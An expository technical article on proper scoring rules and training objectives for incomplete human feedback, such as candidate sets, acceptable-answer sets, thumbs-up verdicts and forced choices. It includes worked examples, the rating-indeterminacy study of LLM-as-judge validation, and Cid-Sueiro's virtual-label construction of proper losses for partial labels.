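# Training objectives for feedback that only marks which answers are acceptable

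## Marks, probability reports and proper scores

Many machine-learning systems learn from human feedback that doesn't identify the best answer. A person may narrow the truth down to a few possibilities, mark every acceptable answer, or approve one answer without comparing it with any other. A training objective is the number that training minimizes or maximizes, and designers have to choose one that suits the feedback they have. Some objectives give a model its best score for reporting honest probabilities, but others give a better score for a false probability. The theory draws on the statistics of forecasting, where people have studied scores that reward honest forecasts since 1950, and on weakly supervised learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with incomplete labels.

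A *mark* is whatever an annotator records about an item. Suppose three annotators are asked which animal is in a photograph of a sled dog. Anna cannot tell a husky from a wolf, so she writes "husky, wolf". Her mark is a *candidate set*, which contains the one true answer but does not show which member it is. Ben has a menu and ticks every correct answer on it, "husky" and "dog". His mark is an *acceptable set*, in which every member is a right answer. Carla is shown only one answer, "husky", which a model proposed, and she clicks thumbs-up. Her mark is a verdict, but if she had given the answer four stars out of five, it would be a rating.

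Candidate sets arise when a cheap source of labels is ambiguous. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026) gives several examples: the names in a caption are candidates for one face in the picture, and the bird species heard in a ten-second recording are candidates for a single stretch of song. Annotators can also produce candidate sets directly. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers label the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and let them choose several labels per image. Ten workers labelled each image, producing 502,190 sets with 712,109 labels in total, about 1.4 per set. When only a few workers had seen an image, their labels often missed the true class, which violates the assumption that a candidate set contains it.

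Some tasks, like theorem proving, have a set of acceptable answers, because any valid proof will do. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, study what a learner can do with the whole set, with a verdict on one proposed answer, or with one correct answer that a demonstrator picks. They construct a problem that a learner can solve from a single full set or a single verdict, but not from any fixed number of demonstrations. Rating tasks can also have several acceptable answers. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare forcing a rater to choose one option with letting the rater select every reasonable one. A rater who finds both "yes" and "no" defensible can only express that in the second format. When they had five commercial language models judge the toxicity of text,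 the usual selection method picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they picked after allowing for several reasonable ratings.

Verdicts are the easiest marks to collect. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes two methods, KTO and BCO, that train language models on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for a single answer to a prompt, with no second answer to compare. A star rating is more detailed, but a four-star rating still does not show whether a five-star answer existed.

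### Two readings of a set

Anna's set and Ben's set can look identical in a data file but have different readings. *A Novel Machine Learning Approach to Data Inconsistency* (2021) gives the standard names for these readings. A disjunctive, or *epistemic*, set describes incomplete knowledge of one thing, where some member of the set is the true one. A conjunctive, or *ontic*, set is a collection whose members all belong. "Nine to five" is ontic when it gives the span of a working day and epistemic when a witness says the phone rang some time between nine and five.

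The reading determines what a model should learn. *Learning from Imprecise and Fuzzy Observations* (2013) argues that training a model to reproduce the sets makes sense under the ontic reading. It makes much less sense under the epistemic reading, because the set describes the annotator's ignorance and the model should instead identify which member is true. Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, make the same distinction between imprecise annotation of a single label and multi-label learning, where several classes may apply at once.

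Candidate sets and acceptable sets also involve different probabilities. For a candidate set, the natural target is the *hidden-answer probabilities*, which give each answer's probability of being the single true one, given the question, and sum to one. For an acceptable set, each answer has its own acceptance probability, and these can sum to more than one because "husky" and "dog" may both be nearly certain to be accepted.

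### Scores that make honesty pay

We first set marks aside and assume that the true answer is always revealed. A model's *report* is the set of probabilities it states or assigns to the answers. A *loss* turns a report and an outcome into a number that training should make small. A *reward* is a number that training should make large, and changing the sign turns one into the other. Because the outcome is unknown when the model makes its report, we judge the report by its *expected loss*, which is the sum of the losses under each possible outcome, each multiplied by the true probability of that outcome.

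A score is *proper* if no report has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher one. If S(p, q) is the expected loss of report p when the truth is q, a proper score satisfies S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for every p and q, and a strictly proper score allows equality only when p = q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the condition in 1956.

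Two strictly proper scores recur throughout the subject. Let p be the reported probability of an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The *Brier score*, or squared-error score, is (p − y)². The *logarithmic score* is minus the logarithm of the probability reported for the outcome that occurred. With more than two answers, the Brier score is the sum of the squared differences over all of them, and the logarithmic score is unchanged.

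For an event with true probability 0.7, a report of 0.7 has a Brier loss of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, so its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A report of 0.9 has losses of 0.01 and 0.81, which average to 0.25 under the same weights. In general, if the true probability is q and the report is p, the expected Brier loss is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from the event's own uncertainty, and no report can change it. The second term is the extra loss from reporting a probability other than q, and it is zero only when p = q. The table shows the same event under four losses, using natural logarithms.

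| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Error rate | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The error-rate column is accuracy turned into a loss. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) defines it as 1 when the report falls on the wrong side of one half, 0 when it falls on the right side, and one half when the report is exactly 0.5. This loss is proper because, if the true probability is 0.7, no report has a lower expected loss than 0.7. It isn't strictly proper, because 0.6, 0.9 and 1 do just as well. Training only for accuracy therefore doesn't favour the true probability over any other number above one half. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and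 colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme example, a loss that always equals 42, which is technically proper but useless because every report gets the same loss.

The last column shows the expected absolute difference |p − y|. For someone who believes the probability is 0.7, it keeps falling as the report p rises to 1.0, so they minimize their expected loss by claiming certainty. Unlike the Brier score, this loss is improper because it rewards a false report.

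Strictly proper scores penalize errors differently, so the choice between them still matters. The Brier, spherical and logarithmic scores are all strictly proper, but *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) notes that only the logarithmic score is unbounded. One confident mistake can therefore dominate a forecaster's average logarithmic score. In a comparison of solar-flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues examine, the Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had an infinite mean logarithmic loss, although their Brier score (0.184) was better than that of Trinity College Dublin's forecasts (0.193).

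### Calibration and accuracy

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. A model can have either without the other. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time but always reports 70% confidence is accurate but badly calibrated.

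Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured how far accuracy and calibration can diverge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The trained model answered 63.0% correctly, but its calibration error was 0.37. This error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share correct, after sorting the answers into ten bins by confidence. A model with the same accuracy that always claimed certainty would have the same error. When they also subtracted a Brier loss on the stated confidence from the reward, accuracy was 62.1% and the calibration error fell to 0.03.

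Forecasts can be calibrated without being informative. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, a forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Her mean Brier loss is 0.21. A colleague who says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one is also calibrated, and his loss is zero. Strictly proper scores reflect both calibration and how well forecasts distinguish wet days from dry ones, so they are a better basis for training than a calibration measure alone.

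### Training on a loss and on a reward

A classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, that turns an input such as a photograph into one probability per answer. It computes a raw score for each answer, and a final step, the softmax, makes the scores positive and scales them to sum to one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) explains training as choosing a loss and tuning the parameters to make it small over a collection of labelled examples. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a single recorded label is the logarithmic score. The training program works out how the average loss would change with each parameter, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. For each example, the step pushes the recorded answer's raw score up in proportion to one minus its reported probability, and pushes every other answer's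 score down in proportion to that answer's reported probability. If 70% of a large set of indistinguishable photographs show huskies, and p is the reported probability of "husky", the upward and downward pushes on "husky" balance when 0.7 × (1 − p) = 0.3 × p, that is, at p = 0.7. Because the loss is strictly proper, training produces honest probabilities, provided that the data are plentiful and the classifier is flexible enough to express them.

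A language model writes an answer by assigning probabilities to pieces of text and sampling from them. To train it on a reward, developers give it a prompt, let it write several answers, rate each one, and update the model so that higher-rated answers become more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure this way and mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users as one source of ratings. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the core of the update is the direction in parameter space that makes an answer more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the answer was. That number is often the answer's reward minus the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. With an *acceptability reward*, which is 1 if the annotator accepts the answer and 0 if not, one accepted answer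 among four gets 1 and each of the three rejected ones gets −1/3. This calculation doesn't use any probability stated in the answer. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, so any incentive to report confidence honestly has to come from another part of the objective.

### When only the mark is visible

Every expected loss in the table requires the outcome y, which Anna's mark does not identify. The logarithmic score uses the probability that the model gave to the true answer, but Anna's "husky, wolf" means that answer could be either. With Ben's mark, there is no single true answer. Carla's thumbs-up is an outcome, but it shows that she accepted "husky" and gives no information about "dog".

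Medical statisticians face a similar problem when a patient is still alive at the end of a study, because the record gives only a lower limit on the time of death. They have adapted the Brier score to such records. Zobolas and colleagues prove that the adapted score is strictly proper if every patient eventually has the event under study, but that it can become improper when follow-up stops early, in which case it gives better scores to forecasts that underestimate survival.

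There are also repairs that work for labels. The theorem on truthful reporting in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) covers Cid-Sueiro's proper losses for partial labels as a special case. These losses depend on the mixing matrix, a table of the probabilities with which each true answer produces each set of marks. Designers of a training run seldom know this matrix exactly. If a model's developers see the marks but never the outcomes, which objectives still make the true probabilities the best report, and what must the developers assume about the annotators? Which false reports do the other objectives reward?

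## Which probabilities the marks can reveal

"The true probability" has one meaning when someone reveals the outcome, but it could refer to any of four quantities when people only mark which answers are acceptable. A number that is correct for one of these quantities may be wrong for another. The table defines all four for a question with three possible answers, A, B and C.

| Quantity | What it is the chance of | What the values sum to | Marks that measure it directly |
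|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-answer probability of A | A is the one true answer | 1, over the answers | None, unless someone reveals the truth |
| Set probability of {A, B} | An annotator marks A and B and nothing else | 1, over the sets | Complete sets |
| Acceptance probability of A | The marked set contains A | The average size of a set | Complete sets, or verdicts on A |
| Forced-choice share of A | An annotator who may pick only one answer picks A | 1, over the answers | Single picks |

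Set probabilities determine acceptance probabilities, because the acceptance probability of A is the sum of the probabilities of all the sets that contain A. They don't determine hidden-answer probabilities, which also depend on which member of each set was true, or forced-choice shares, which also depend on which member the annotator would have picked.

### Four quantities from the same sets

Suppose annotators mark {A, B} with probability 0.5, {B, C} with probability 0.3 and {A} alone with probability 0.2. The acceptance probability of A is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. B gets 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and C gets 0.3, so the three sum to 1.8.

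If each annotator picks only one answer, and people with two acceptable answers choose evenly between them, A gets 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45 of the picks, B gets 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40, and C gets 0.15. A gets the most picks even though more people accept B. The shares also depend on how people break ties. If everyone picks whichever acceptable answer comes first on the list, A gets 0.7, B gets 0.3, and C gets nothing.

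The same sets could also be candidate sets, each containing one unidentified true answer. If the true answer is A whenever annotators mark {A, B} and C whenever they mark {B, C}, then the probabilities that A, B and C are the true answer are 0.7, 0 and 0.3. If the true answer is B in both situations, they are 0.2, 0.8 and 0. Both possibilities fit the sets equally well, so B's probability of being the true answer could be anything from 0 to 0.8. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about how annotators form their sets.

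Forced-choice shares are easy to mistake for hidden-answer probabilities, since both give one number per answer and sum to one. If developers train a classifier with cross-entropy on single picks, it learns the forced-choice shares. An output of 0.45 for A would then be an accurate forecast of how many people pick A, but far too low as an estimate of how many would accept it.

### What verdicts on single answers leave open

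A second group of annotators uses five sets: {A, B, C} with probability 0.2, {A, B} with 0.3, {A} with 0.2, {B} with 0.2 and {B, C} with 0.1. Adding these up as before gives acceptance probabilities of 0.7 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.3 for C, the same as in the first group, although the two groups differ in other ways.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance probabilities of A, B and C | 0.7, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.3 |
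| Chance that A and C are both acceptable | 0 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one of A and C is acceptable | 1 | 0.8 |
| Forced-choice shares, with even tie-breaking | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.42, 0.47, 0.12 |

The difference matters to a system that shows its user two suggestions. If it shows A and C, every user in the first group finds something acceptable, but one in five users in the second group finds nothing acceptable. The acceptance probabilities do not reveal this difference.

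Suppose every annotator gives a verdict on only one answer, as Carla did with "husky". In both groups, 70% of the verdicts on A, 80% of those on B and 30% of those on C are favourable. The two groups would produce the same data however many people took part, so no loss computed from that data could reward a model for telling them apart. A Brier loss on each verdict is strictly proper for the acceptance probabilities, and a model trained on it can accurately report 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3. If the model also states a probability that A and C are both acceptable, the verdicts can't be used to check that number.

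Asking the same annotator about two answers gives more information than asking about one. With three answers, there are seven possible non-empty sets of acceptable answers. Their probabilities sum to one, so six numbers determine them all. The three acceptance probabilities for single answers and the three for pairs are exactly enough. With ten answers, there are 1,023 non-empty sets, which require 1,022 numbers, but single answers and pairs supply only 55.

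All of this assumes that the acceptable set varies, either between annotators or between questions that the model cannot distinguish. If everyone agrees on one fixed set for a question, one reliable verdict per answer is enough to reconstruct it. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, assign each question a fixed set of acceptable labels and study how much a learner gains from seeing more of it. The learner answers a long series of questions and after each one sees either one correct answer, one correct answer plus a verdict on its own, or the full set. They compare its number of unacceptable answers with the number of errors made by the best rule in some fixed collection, where even that rule may be imperfect.

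For one collection of only three rules, a learner's shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of questions if it sees one correct answer each time, but stays below a constant if it sees the full sets. With the added verdict, the shortfall grows at most slightly faster than the square root of the number of questions. Proportional growth is possible even though the comparison favors the learner, which needs to give only one acceptable answer, while a rule counts as wrong unless it names the whole set exactly.

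### What a forced choice hides

Pour and colleagues also construct an extreme example of misleading picks. The answers are the numbers 1 to 100. A coin toss at the start decides whether 1 or 2 will be acceptable on every round. Each round, a number drawn at random from 3 to 100 is also acceptable, and the pick, which is the number shown to the learner as a correct answer, is always this random one. The reliable answer therefore has an acceptance probability of 1 but a 0 share of the picks. A learner that sees only the picks has no evidence for choosing between 1 and 2.

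Human raters are less perverse, but they too have to break ties when a form allows one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, model the process in steps. A rater starts with a *stable response set*, which holds the options that she would consistently endorse if she worked carefully. Through inattention she may arrive at a different set, her observed response set. An *error matrix*, E, lists the probability of each observed set given each stable one. If the form allows only one option, she then picks a member of her observed set, and a *forced-choice matrix*, F, lists the probability of each pick given each observed set. When θ is the list of stable-set probabilities and O the list of forced-choice shares, the model is

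O = F E θ.

In a hypothetical example, 100 people rate a comment as "toxic" or "not toxic". After careful thought, 20 would endorse only "toxic", 30 only "not toxic" and 50 both. But ten of the 50 overlook the case for "toxic", so the observed sets contain only "toxic" for 20 people, only "not toxic" for 40 and both for 40. A quarter of those last 40 pick "toxic", so the final count is 30 for "toxic" and 70 for "not toxic". Yet 60 people had "toxic" in their observed sets, and 70 would have had it there without the error.

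The developers can't work backwards from the picks, even if nobody makes errors and they know F exactly. In each row below, a quarter of the people who hold both options pick "toxic".

| Endorse only "toxic" | Endorse only "not toxic" | Endorse both | Pick "toxic" | Accept "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| 10 | 10 | 80 | 30 | 90 |

If four people endorse both options but must choose one, one might pick "toxic" and three "not toxic". Four people who each endorse only the option they pick could give the same answers, so the picks can't distinguish the two groups. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, in their setting without rater error, the forced-choice shares determine the response-set probabilities only if no one can hold a set with more than one option. This is because the column of F for a larger set is always a weighted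 average of the columns for its members, which leaves more unknowns than the equations can determine.

They call a task *fully specified* when every rater has exactly one option that fits. Designers can sometimes achieve this by changing the form, for instance by adding a clearly defined "maybe" to a yes-or-no question or a "tie" to a comparison of two answers. Raters who would have endorsed both original options can then pick the new one, which shows that they endorse both.

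For existing data, the alternative is to ask some people in both formats. This gives the probability β that someone who picked "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". In the middle row of the table, 30 of the 70 people who picked "not toxic" endorsed both options, so β is about 0.43. The acceptance probability of "toxic" is then 0.30 + 0.43 × 0.70 = 0.60, which is the correct value.

This correction can be wrong for individual items because Guerdan and colleagues estimate one β for a whole task. If the three rows of the table were three comments in the same task, the average β would again be 0.43, and the corrected acceptance probability would be 0.60 for all three comments. That is right on average, but 30 percentage points too high for the first comment and 30 too low for the last.

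### Choosing an automated judge

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this loss of information matters when developers choose an automated judge, a language model that rates other models' outputs in place of a person. Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its ratings with human ones. The study used nine commercial language models as judges on 11 tasks from existing datasets, including rating toxicity, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and rating the fluency and factual consistency of summaries. Each judge rated every item ten times when told to choose one option, and ten times when told to select all options that could reasonably apply.

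For each measure of agreement between judges and humans, the researchers picked the judge that scored best and tested it on two practical tasks. These were filtering, where the judge should suppress the same outputs as human raters would, and estimating how common a property such as toxicity is. Standard validation with forced choices selected judges that performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with response sets. An earlier version of the paper, under another title, gave 34% for toxicity alone.

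Much of the trouble came from how the judges broke ties. On the fluency of summaries, the estimated β ranged from 0.1 for one judge to 0.53 for another. Two judges who agree on which ratings are reasonable can therefore give different forced choices, and the one whose tie-breaking happens to match the human raters' looks better. On one of the sentence-pair tasks, the judge that agreed best with people by a standard measure, Cohen's kappa, also gave the best estimate of how common the property was. But on fluency, choosing the judge whose forced-choice shares were closest to the humans' led to GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimates. That choice added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. In another failure, illustrated in the study's code repository (under the account lguerdan), the best judge, o3-Mini, ranks only fourth under forced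 choice.

The datasets held only people's forced choices, so the researchers simulated the human response sets. They assumed a value of β for the human raters, computed which answers those raters would have accepted, and repeated this over the range of values they had measured in the judges. When the assumed β was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best measure based on forced choices did nearly as well as response sets. The 31% therefore depends on how often real people see more than one reasonable rating, which the study didn't measure.

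The simulation also allowed indeterminacy in only one direction. Some raters who picked the negative option, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one, but nobody who picked the positive option would have accepted the negative. The conversion tables in the appendix give some of the raters who picked "not toxic" a set containing only "toxic", which contradicts the model's rule that people pick from their sets. This error leaves the acceptance probability of "toxic" unchanged but makes that of "not toxic" too low. The model also assumes that all raters share the same error and forced-choice matrices. One matrix will not describe both experts and other users if experts tend to resolve doubtful cases as "not toxic" and other users resolve them as "toxic".

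Where designers can't remove the overlap between options, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets and comparing the judge's acceptance probabilities with the human ones by squared error. In their experiments, a small sample in both formats did almost as well, though the paper gives its size as 100 pairs in one place and 200 in another. Their advice for developers who have only forced choices is less consistent. In the conclusion, they recommend the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the human shares first. The order matters because swapping the two distributions changes the result, and in an appendix caption they report that the opposite order works better. The notes in the lguerdan repository recommend the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead.

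Response sets can contain mistakes too. Guerdan and colleagues prove that errors do not change the ranking of two judges if the direction of the errors meets a certain condition. Their simulations, where the errors were unrelated to the differences between the judges, showed little change. This is reassuring for choosing a judge but less helpful for training a model to report probabilities, because the errors make the probabilities themselves wrong. In the example with 100 raters, a model trained on the observed sets would learn 0.60 for "toxic" instead of the stable value of 0.70.

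### Whose acceptance the number describes

Critics can object that "acceptable" has no fixed meaning, so an acceptance probability cannot be correct or incorrect. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two reasons a task may lack a single correct response. The task may be ambiguous, meaning that it gives too little information to settle what it is asking about, or vague, meaning that it does not make clear where to draw the line. The comment "that was sick" is ambiguous because it may express admiration or disgust, and the rest of the conversation would probably show which. Whether a blunt reply is rude enough to count as toxic is a vague question, and reading more of the conversation may not settle it.

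Response sets do not remove vagueness. In the toxicity task, the instructions separate "toxic" from "very toxic" by whether a comment is "somewhat likely" or "very likely" to make the reader leave a discussion. They also ask raters to tick every option that "could reasonably apply", and "reasonably" is vague too. A strict rater may tick one box and a generous rater three, even if they have the same opinion of the comment. Rewording the instruction would change both what they tick and the acceptance probability.

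The later paper by Guerdan and colleagues gives the number a definite meaning by treating the rater as a random draw from a population, such as all the users in a region, a demographic group or a body of experts like licensed radiologists. An acceptance probability of 0.6 for "toxic" then means that 60% of this population, given these instructions, would include "toxic" among the reasonable ratings. A model can be right or wrong about that percentage even if there is no further fact about whether the comment is toxic. Under a Brier loss on the verdict of a randomly drawn rater, reporting 0.6 minimizes the expected loss. If the developers recruit raters from one population and deploy the model to another, the report that minimizes the loss in training may be wrong for the people who use the model.

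Response sets still require a decision about how much acceptance is enough. The study uses a threshold, τ, and counts an item as toxic if at least that share of raters include "toxic" in their response sets. The comment with an acceptance probability of 0.6 is toxic at a threshold of 0.5 and harmless at 0.7. Its forced-choice share of 0.3 would make it harmless at both. With response sets, the designers choose the threshold openly, whereas a forced choice leaves the decision to how each rater tends to break ties.

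The population reading also assumes that each rater has a stable response set. In a vague case, a careful rater might accept an answer on Monday and reject it on Tuesday because she has no fixed set. The error matrix would then count her indecision as a mistake. Developers could look for this by asking the same people the same question twice.

Even with the population and the wording fixed, a report of 0.7 can describe different situations. In one, a model cannot distinguish ten questions, and its answer is acceptable to everybody on seven of them and to nobody on the other three. In another, 70% of people accept the answer on each of the ten questions. If one person judges each answer, 0.7 has the lowest expected Brier loss in both situations. Having two people judge each answer can distinguish the situations, because the two always agree in the first but agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3²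 = 0.58 in the second, if they judge independently.

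## When a loss on candidate sets rewards the true probabilities

Candidate sets alone don't determine the probabilities of the hidden answers, so B's probability in the earlier example could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. In *Proper losses for learning from partial labels*, Cid-Sueiro (2012) worked out what developers must know about their annotators to determine these probabilities, and how they can then build a loss that is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones.

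### The mixing matrix

Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C. Every annotator marks only the true answer with probability 0.4, and otherwise also marks a distractor, one of the two wrong answers chosen with equal probability. The *mixing matrix*, M, lists the probability of each marked set given each true answer.

| Mark | A is true | B is true | C is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
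| {B} | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| {C} | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| {A, B} | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| {A, C} | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| {B, C} | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each column sums to one. If q is the list of hidden-answer probabilities and s the list of set probabilities, then

s = M q.

For example, if q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the mark {A, B} has probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.27.

Other kinds of marks have their own matrices, which *The Weak Supervision Landscape* (2022) catalogues by type. If annotators give each item one label, which may be wrong, the matrix is square, with a row and a column for each answer. An extra row can stand for items that nobody labelled. Cid-Sueiro's definition also allows sets that leave out the true answer.

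### From a loss on marks to a loss on answers

Let W_i(p) be the loss that a report p receives when the annotator makes mark i, and let m_ij be the entry of M for mark i and true answer j. The expected loss is the sum of the W_i(p), each weighted by the probability of its mark. Replacing s with M q and regrouping the terms by true answer gives

Σ_i s_i W_i(p) = Σ_j q_j [Σ_i m_ij W_i(p)].

The bracket is the report's average loss when j is the true answer. It depends only on j and p, so it is an ordinary loss on true answers, which Cid-Sueiro calls the *equivalent loss*. In matrix form, the list of equivalent losses is M transposed times the list of mark losses. The two expected losses are equal for every report and every truth, so the loss on marks is proper exactly when its equivalent loss is, and the same holds for strict properness.

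Developers can use this to test any proposed loss. Let L(A) be the loss when the true answer is A, under an ordinary strictly proper loss such as the Brier or logarithmic score. A simple way to score a set is to add up the losses of its members, so the loss for {A, B} is L(A) + L(B). Under the matrix above, the equivalent loss when A is true is L(A) + 0.3 L(B) + 0.3 L(C). The last two terms reward the model for giving probability to wrong answers. If the true probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the best report under this loss is about (0.49, 0.28, 0.23).

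### When even a known matrix is not enough

Knowing M is not always enough to recover the true probabilities. Suppose annotators always mark {A, C} when A is true and {B, C} when B is true, and choose between those two sets by a fair coin toss when C is true. The column of M for C is then the average of the columns for A and B. Annotators will mark each set half the time if A and B each have probability 0.5, and also if C is certain. Every report therefore has the same expected loss in both cases, so no loss can make the true probabilities the only best report in each.

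To avoid this, the columns of M must be linearly independent, meaning that no column is a weighted combination of the others. This requires at least as many possible marks as answers. *Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification* (Yoshida, Takenouchi and Sugiyama, 2021) gives a case with three answers and three marks that still fails. Annotators give a single label that is wrong two thirds of the time, with the errors split evenly between the other two labels. Each label then appears a third of the time whatever the true answer is, so the labels contain no information about it.

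If M's columns are independent, it has a *left inverse*, a matrix M⁺ for which M⁺M leaves every list of probabilities unchanged. Developers could then estimate the set probabilities s and compute q = M⁺s. Cid-Sueiro objects that the number of possible sets roughly doubles with each extra answer, so estimating their probabilities soon becomes infeasible. He instead builds the inversion into the loss, so the model can learn q without first learning s.

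### Virtual labels

His construction starts from a general formula for proper losses, the *Savage form*. Write the true answer as a list y, with 1 for that answer and 0 for the others. A loss is proper if and only if it has the form

L(y, p) = h(p) + g(p) · (y − p),

where h is a concave function, one that curves downwards like a dome, and g(p) is its slope at p. (At a kink, g(p) can be the slope of any plane that touches the dome there without cutting into it.) The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The value h(p) is the expected loss of a forecaster who reports p when p is the truth.

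When the truth is q, the average of y is q, so the expected loss of reporting p is h(p) + g(p) · (q − p). This is the height at q of the plane that touches the dome at p. This plane never passes below the dome, so the lowest possible expected loss is h(q), which the forecaster gets by reporting q. For a single event under the Brier score, h(p) = p(1 − p), with slope 1 − 2p. Reporting 0.9 when the truth is 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.09 + (−0.8) × (0.7 − 0.9) = 0.25, which matches the earlier direct calculation.

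The label y enters this formula only through multiplication and addition. Developers can therefore replace it with any other list that has the same average, and the expected loss of every report will stay the same. Cid-Sueiro calls the replacement a *virtual label*. It depends only on the mark, and when j is the true answer it must average to 1 for j and 0 for every other answer. With ỹ as the virtual label, the loss on marks becomes

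W(p) = h(p) + g(p) · (ỹ − p).

Each column of a left inverse of M can serve as the virtual label for one mark. When there are more marks than answers, M has many left inverses, and developers can choose among them. Cid-Sueiro presents the formula as covering every proper loss on marks. Yoshida and colleagues later proved that a complete description needs an extra term, which can vary with the mark and the report but averages to zero whatever the true probabilities are. This term is needed for some losses that convert the report into a forecast of the mark and score that forecast.

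### One true answer and a random distractor

Virtual labels for the annotators in the table come from a few equations. When A is true and annotators write only {A}, the loss should be L(A), so W{A} = L(A). When they add a random distractor, half the marks are {A, B} and half are {A, C}, and the average should again be L(A). The same reasoning for B and C gives

½ W{A, B} + ½ W{A, C} = L(A)

½ W{A, B} + ½ W{B, C} = L(B)

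½ W{A, C} + ½ W{B, C} = L(C).

Adding the equations for A and B and subtracting the one for C leaves

W{A, B} = L(A) + L(B) − L(C).

The virtual label of {A, B} is therefore (1, 1, −1). If A is true, the average over the two possible sets is ½[L(A) + L(B) − L(C)] + ½[L(A) + L(C) − L(B)] = L(A), as required. The L(B) and L(C) terms cancel because B and C are equally likely to be added.

The next table shows the logarithmic version of this loss for an honest report when the truth is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

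| Mark | Probability | Virtual label | Loss of the honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.28 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.36 |
| {B} | 0.08 | (0, 1, 0) | 1.61 |
| {C} | 0.04 | (0, 0, 1) | 2.30 |
| {A, B} | 0.27 | (1, 1, −1) | −0.34 |
| {A, C} | 0.24 | (1, −1, 1) | 1.05 |
| {B, C} | 0.09 | (−1, 1, 1) | 3.56 |
| Average | | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.80 |

The average of 0.80 is the same expected loss that reporting the true probabilities would have if annotators always revealed the correct answer. The report of (0.49, 0.28, 0.23), which had the lowest expected loss when the loss was a plain sum over the set, now has an expected loss of 0.90. A negative loss on a single mark does not affect properness, which depends on the expected loss, but negative weights can cause trouble when a flexible network trains on a finite dataset.

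*Consistency of Losses for Learning from Weak Labels* (Cid-Sueiro, García-García and Santos-Rodríguez, 2014) extends the rule to any number of answers. With c answers and a set of size k, each answer in the set gets a weight of 1 and each answer outside it gets −(k − 1)/(c − k). For a set of three out of ten answers, the other seven each get −2/7. The weights average to 1 for the true answer and 0 for every other answer if, for each true answer, all sets of the same size that contain it are equally likely. Developers don't need to know how often annotators use each size. The formula is undefined for a set that contains every answer, because it would divide by zero.

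### Which unknown habits one loss can cover

The derivation of W{A, B} does not use the 0.4 in the table. Its equations hold separately for annotators who write A alone and for those who add a random distractor, so they also hold for any mixture of the two. The same loss therefore remains strictly proper even if the distractor rate is unknown or varies between answers or questions.

Cid-Sueiro calls the marking habits that a loss can handle for a given true answer that answer's *ambiguity set*. To design a loss, developers list a few basic habits for each answer. Each habit assigns a probability to every possible mark. For A, the habits could be "always {A}" and "{A, B} or {A, C} with equal probability". Developers then require the average loss under each of A's habits to be L(A), and do the same for the other answers. This gives one equation per habit and one unknown loss per possible mark.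 The construction works if, across all answers, there are as many habits as possible marks and no habit is a combination of the others.

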